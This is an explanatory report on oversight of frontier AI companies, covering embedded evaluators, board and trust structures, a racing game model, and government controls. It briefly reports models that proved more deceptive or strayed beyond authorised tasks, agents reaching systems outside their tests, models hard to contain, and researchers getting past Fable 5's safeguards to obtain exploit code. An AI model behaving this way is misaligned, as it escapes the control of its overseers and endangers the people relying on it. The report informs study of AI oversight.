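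The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the state's environmental regulator. Truthful reports probably helped because the regulator could act on them.

The trial made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Still, the trial gives good reasons to ask who chooses an AI evaluator, who pays them, whether anyone repeats the evaluation and who acts on the result.

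### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let such evaluators in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. It explained that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

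The METR team has six people. Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, and it encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice, and it normally cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic says it withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident. The rest of METR's staff are kept apart from the team's work.

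Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides what falls within them. METR can say publicly how much access it received and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish anything.

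Two reviews that METR published on 5 November give some idea of what outsiders can learn this way. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

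METR also compared Anthropic's public account with a private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

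This resembles the readings just below the limit in Gujarat, except that here the checker objected publicly. Without access to the private report, no outsider would have known there was anything to object to.

The redactions are more worrying. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic to explain them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous, but a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason.

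### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before OpenAI repairs it. But a long delay could mean that customers read about a model's faults months after they start using it.

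Each assessor has a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

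The published terms differ considerably between evaluators.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, with a few exclusions | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
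| What they may publish | Their analysis, without a veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the developer may redact | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Outside evaluators face particular limits on reporting what a developer's employees tell them. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the company's right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and Apollo may need that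 right because of these terms.

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a manager cut a safety test short. The assessor could look for the test's logs, which might show whether the claim is true. If there were no logs, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

Employees may also find it hard to talk to assessors at all. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have any substantive conversation. That would discourage most employees who wanted to complain about their boss. OpenAI replied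 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues, rightly it seems, that it falls short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

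### How do they compare with the auditors in Gujarat?

The evaluators' pay is better arranged than it was for Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. OpenAI covers the computing and equipment Transluce uses in its pilot but pays it nothing else. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay evaluators, and it is discussing trials that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves. But no such pool exists yet, and Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to do evaluations, an arrangement much closer to Gujarat's old system.

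Developers still choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, though it says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be a real check because it has too few staff and many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

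An evaluator that takes no fee may still soften a report to keep its access, as an auditor in Gujarat might have done to keep a client. METR's conduct so far is some evidence against this. It has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public, and it also lists a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR concluded in these reviews that the present risk was low, so it has not yet had to publish a finding that might force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

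The biggest difference is that hardly anyone can repeat the evaluators' measurements. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with their own instruments, but another group checking METR's work would need similar access and would have to agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that it is too early to talk about auditing claims that companies have not yet put in testable form. If she is right, publishing the evidence matters more for AI than it did for pollution, because other researchers need it to learn which methods work.

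A second team could still help, because if both teams studied the same training run without seeing each other's drafts, their disagreements would at least show where the evidence was weak. Anthropic says it would like several evaluators to have METR's level of access and publish separate analyses. The four assessors at OpenAI mostly have different tasks, so their work allows fewer such comparisons.

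Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant for what an honest auditor found. METR and Transluce can publish a warning, but the agreements do not give them power to stop anything. A bad report might still drive away a developer's customers or prompt a government to act. That threat is weaker when the most damaging evidence is redacted.

Giving outside evaluators access is still a stronger signal than publishing a policy, because a developer with a serious fault to hide risks exposing it. Anthropic's arrangement is probably a stronger signal than OpenAI's, since its evaluators can see more and have fewer limits on what they publish. OpenAI's is harder to interpret, because either a careful company or one that wanted credit for openness at little risk might begin with a short pilot. The assessment planned for 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations, especially if Transluce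 publishes a list of the requests that OpenAI refused.

Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. The Gujarat example supports paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them. Random assignment would achieve little at present, however, because few organisations have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both companies.

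## Can private companies be trusted to develop advanced AI?

Private companies train nearly all of the most capable AI models, so everyone else already relies on them to some extent. Embedded evaluators and scorecards give outsiders some idea of how a company behaves today. But who can overrule its managers and what its rivals are doing matter more to how it will behave when safety becomes expensive.

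### What companies do well, and who pays when they fail

The main argument for trusting companies is that they know how to do the work. The engineers who trained a model are often the first to understand why it failed a test, and they can change it without waiting for a legislature to approve funding. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds that good safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for.

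Customers, courts and rivals can also hold companies to account. A hospital that finds made-up drug doses in a model's output can switch to another company's model next month, while a citizen who distrusts a ministry may have to wait years for an election. A court can make a company hand over its emails and pay compensation. Rivals have the skill to find a company's faults and a reason to publicise them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for unsafe behaviour and published the results.

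These pressures work best when the customer is the person who gets hurt. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers may be satisfied with the product even though the hospital is harmed. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own industry in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge it for the risks it creates.

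Lawsuits only partly solve this, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $50 billion but carry a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $10 billion, so it can still expect to profit from the release. This gap between the expected damage and the developer's expected loss exists whenever the possible damage is much larger than the company's worth.

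### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the earliest investors was a hundred times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

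The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

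The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff or Microsoft's computers. They made their position harder by explaining very little about the decision. An independent review later found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The crisis therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But such a board might well face the same opposition, since stopping a model could also cost employees and investors a lot of money.

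In late 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had power over the nonprofit's assets, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. When the restructuring was completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of a public benefit corporation. Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Microsoft held about 27%, and the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns.

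The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety. These powers are strong on paper, but when the arrangement began, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people would have been reviewing their own decisions.

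### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders did not think this was enough. Anthropic says this legal form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and gave it a special share that lets it elect some of the directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

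The trust's influence comes mainly through those directors. If all four agreed, they could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees cannot give him orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. Both reports could be true if the trust can block only rare decisions, such as a merger.

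The trust's majority is also weaker than its four of seven seats suggest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that if the trust picks a director for one of those four seats, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust might have only three directors it had freely chosen. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and many of Anthropic's employees also own shares.

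A vacancy could have a similar effect, and in early October one of the trust's four seats was empty. The blogger loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tied vote. If the directors had split three to three on whether to dismiss him, he could have cast the deciding vote unless he stood aside.

Shareholders may be able to override the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how large that supermajority must be now.

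### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering and a private sale to seven companies together raised nearly $120 billion, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of it. The general shareholder vote elects the remaining three directors. The new charter gives 50.1% of that vote to a single share held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, and selling more ordinary shares does not reduce that percentage. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

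The filing justifies this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). The arrangement protects them from impatient investors. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. But it offers no protection if the founders become reckless or start to care more about winning, so stopping them would depend mostly on the trust.

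The offering also gave more people the right to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. People who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, even if a model has harmed them.

The financial pressure may matter more than the votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic must pay these bills whether or not its next model is safe to release. Some of its suppliers also lend it money with conditions attached, although Zinner found no evidence that any had used their contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

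| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who chooses the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four and the founders normally choose three |
| Who chooses the people above the board? | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors |
| Have they used their power? | The old nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned in four days | The trust has appointed directors but is not publicly known to have removed any |

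Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on a power to stop a model until someone has used that power or tested it in front of independent observers. The trust has not faced such a test. As far as outsiders know, the safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation has not either.

### Why neither company slows down alone

Even a board that cared only about the public might decide to keep racing. Suppose companies A and B are each about to finish a powerful model and could spend another six months checking it. In this table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

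| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. But if B slows down, A can get 4 by racing and taking B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each.

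A penalty for racing could change the outcome. If the penalty were 2 points, A would get only 2 by racing against a slower rival and −1 by racing against a fast one, so it would do better to slow down in both cases. An outside party would have to impose the penalty, because neither company can impose it on the other.

The problem is easier if racing alone is unattractive, perhaps because the company's own model might escape its control. Suppose each 4 in the table becomes a 2, and B slows down with probability *p*. A can then expect 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from racing, so it should slow down whenever *p* is above one half. Outside inspectors might then be enough, because they could show each company what the other was doing.

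The more rivals A has, the harder it is for A to be confident that they will all slow down. If A has five rivals and each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that they all will is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten rivals, it is about 35%.

Real companies also face this choice more than once, so each could threaten to start racing again if another cheats. That threat is weaker if a few months' lead could become permanent, for example because the leading company's AI speeds up its own research.

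### Calls to slow down

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details remained to be worked out. Amodei also acknowledged that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he thought a more ambitious global agreement was unlikely.

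It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. In both versions of the table, each company gains when its rival slows down, so a leader who intended to race might say the same thing. Concrete proposals are more informative because rivals can examine the details and say whether they would accept them.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control.

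OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. One that always gave it a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Developers might agree, for example, that nobody may go below a certain perplexity on a chosen set of texts until they have shown that their safeguards work.

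Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company might, for instance, make its model slightly worse at predicting the chosen texts without making it less useful. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

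Kaplan's objections seem strong, and the old export limits on computers show how outdated a convenient measure can become. But his objections apply to the measure, not to shared limits. Although Anthropic gave up little by publishing comparable figures, doing so was useful because it gave OpenAI something to check and respond to.

Any shared limit would also need somebody to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, of the two companies' June proposals, Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, while OpenAI's would not let the evaluator block a release. Anthropic's version comes closer to the penalty that the companies in the table need. Competition law might also prevent rivals from agreeing among themselves to improve their products more slowly.

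### How the companies behaved in 2026

OpenAI did slow down at some points in 2026. In August it revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The next month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

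Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. These decisions are better evidence than a policy or a speech because delay costs money. But they do not show what OpenAI would do if the delay had no obvious end. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately when Altman postponed the listing.

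Other evidence is less reassuring. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had reached computer systems outside their tests. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what the first signs meant. Basu cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, whose job was to judge whether a model had become too dangerous. People familiar with the change told the newspaper that senior researchers had moved to other teams. OpenAI denied dismantling the team. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, points out that the report came just after OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. Under its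 own framework, OpenAI should halt development if a model has that ability.

Moving safety researchers closer to the engineers might help them find problems earlier, but it might also leave them reporting to managers who are waiting to release a product. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happened. OpenAI has broken up a safety team before, though. In July 2023 it promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a group working on how to control AI smarter than people, but disbanded the group less than a year later.

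Some employees have left in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

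Resigning can require real sacrifice, so it is fairly good evidence that the person is sincere, though not that they are right. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its safety methods work, puts the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and has stayed. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, urges safety-minded staff to quit. If many left, the companies would lose some of their most capable critics, and the people who stayed would probably be more optimistic. But if the critics stay and managers ignore them, their presence may only make a company look more careful than it is.

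Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to the article, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

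Keeping a model inside the company would protect the public from misuse by customers, but as Anthropic told Axios, it does not make the model safe. It would also weaken one argument for trusting companies, because customers cannot complain about a model they have never used. Both companies said they might slow down. The report suggests that people inside the companies can see serious problems, which is reassuring about their competence, but many of them doubt that the problems can be fixed in time.

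### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, which Trump ordered federal agencies to rename that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks companies to establish:

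1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
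4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now it creates no legal duties.

This leaves a board committee to decide whether a problem is serious enough to delay a release and whether the company has fixed it. None of the four layers gives the outside auditor the power to stop a model. The committee's independence depends on who can replace its members. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could remove directors who blocked a model he wanted to release.

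Among the accord's supporters, Zuckerberg called it a starting point for standards across the industry. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* quotes Musk describing it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

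Critics object that nobody can enforce it. Newsweek, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality is perhaps the last word one would associate with American boardrooms. A headline in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) is harsher. Even before the signing, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, had argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI safety needs more than self-regulation. He was concerned with how to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest.

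The accord is probably better than nothing, because an internal team and a board committee create records of who knew about a problem and when. A court or legislature could use those records later. But Musk's comparison is a little generous, since the accord calls for each company to hire an outside auditor rather than for the companies to inspect one another.

American nuclear operators inspect one another, and this has worked partly because a government regulator could close their plants. The US government showed in June that it could force an AI company to withdraw a model, so the companies have some reason to take its wishes seriously. But the accord does not connect that power to the audits, and Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves". A company that ignored its auditor's findings would not be breaking the law.

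## Can national governments be trusted to control advanced AI?

The White House accord leaves companies free to ignore their auditors, but a national government could make that illegal. It could fine a developer, demand its records or order it to withdraw a model, and it has courts and police to enforce those orders. Rival companies cannot penalize one another for racing, so a government is the obvious candidate to do it.

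### What governments can do, and what could go wrong

An elected government also has a better claim to decide than a company does, because it has a duty to everyone in the country, including people who have never used an AI model. If a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the patients can vote against the politicians who allowed the model's release. Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. A government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons can check whether a model would help someone build one, while a company's testers may not be legally allowed to know the correct answers.

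But governments often lack the staff to use these advantages. An engineer who understands frontier models can usually earn far more at an AI developer than in government. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the Trump administration cut the staff of the federal cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Trump then made it one of three agencies responsible for setting up tests of AI models.

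Officials have good reasons to classify tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, but secrecy can also make it harder to notice a careless test or a favour to a friendly company.

A government may also be racing against other governments. If it fears that another country will build more powerful AI first, it faces the same dilemma as a company with a fast rival, and no higher authority can fine it for going too fast. In the 1950s, members of Congress pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to hurry out of a similar fear.

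Finally, a government can use AI against its own citizens or political opponents. A company with a powerful model can cheat or spy on its customers, but unlike a government, it can't arrest them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

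At the end of February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and it soon did. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the armed forces and by defence contractors in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, according to Tech Policy Press.

The department had made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

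The department has a reasonable argument that the elected president who commands the armed forces, rather than Anthropic, should decide which lawful operations the company's software supports. If Anthropic could choose, it would have a say in defence policy that it has no obvious right to. But the department could have bought its AI from someone else. By restricting its contractors too, it gave other developers reason to fear refusing its terms.

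A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes also protects citizens no better than the law does. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that American laws against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the department can change many of the rules itself.

### An order that ruled out licensing

On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. His administration became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

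On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together.

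The order also states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing, which would require official permission to build or release a model. The Brennan Center reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected that draft because he worried it would stifle innovation.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day review period ends with a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they can have the model before everyone else, so a developer and the government could keep a model within a small group indefinitely.

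Others thought the order was a good start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government test of when a model becomes dangerous gives review a firmer basis than Biden's order did, and that a workable mandatory system would need such a test.

### Export controls on two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defending computer systems.

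On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Although the Commerce Department had used an export law, Americans also lost access.

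The letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says it then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same code. In its view, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

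Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate, so the report was probably accurate about what the model had done. The two companies' evidence can be consistent, because a way past safeguards may work without giving attackers anything new.

Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks more requests that are harmless. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong before and after it added the filter.

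The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong people. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued older work, but Anthropic made the promises after the government had shown that it could shut down the company's main product in an evening.

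### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback on them.

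OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it was cooperating because this seemed the best route to a wide release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that limiting access also keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems.

On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. No law had required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

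### A framework that few people have read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the hacking tests, but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

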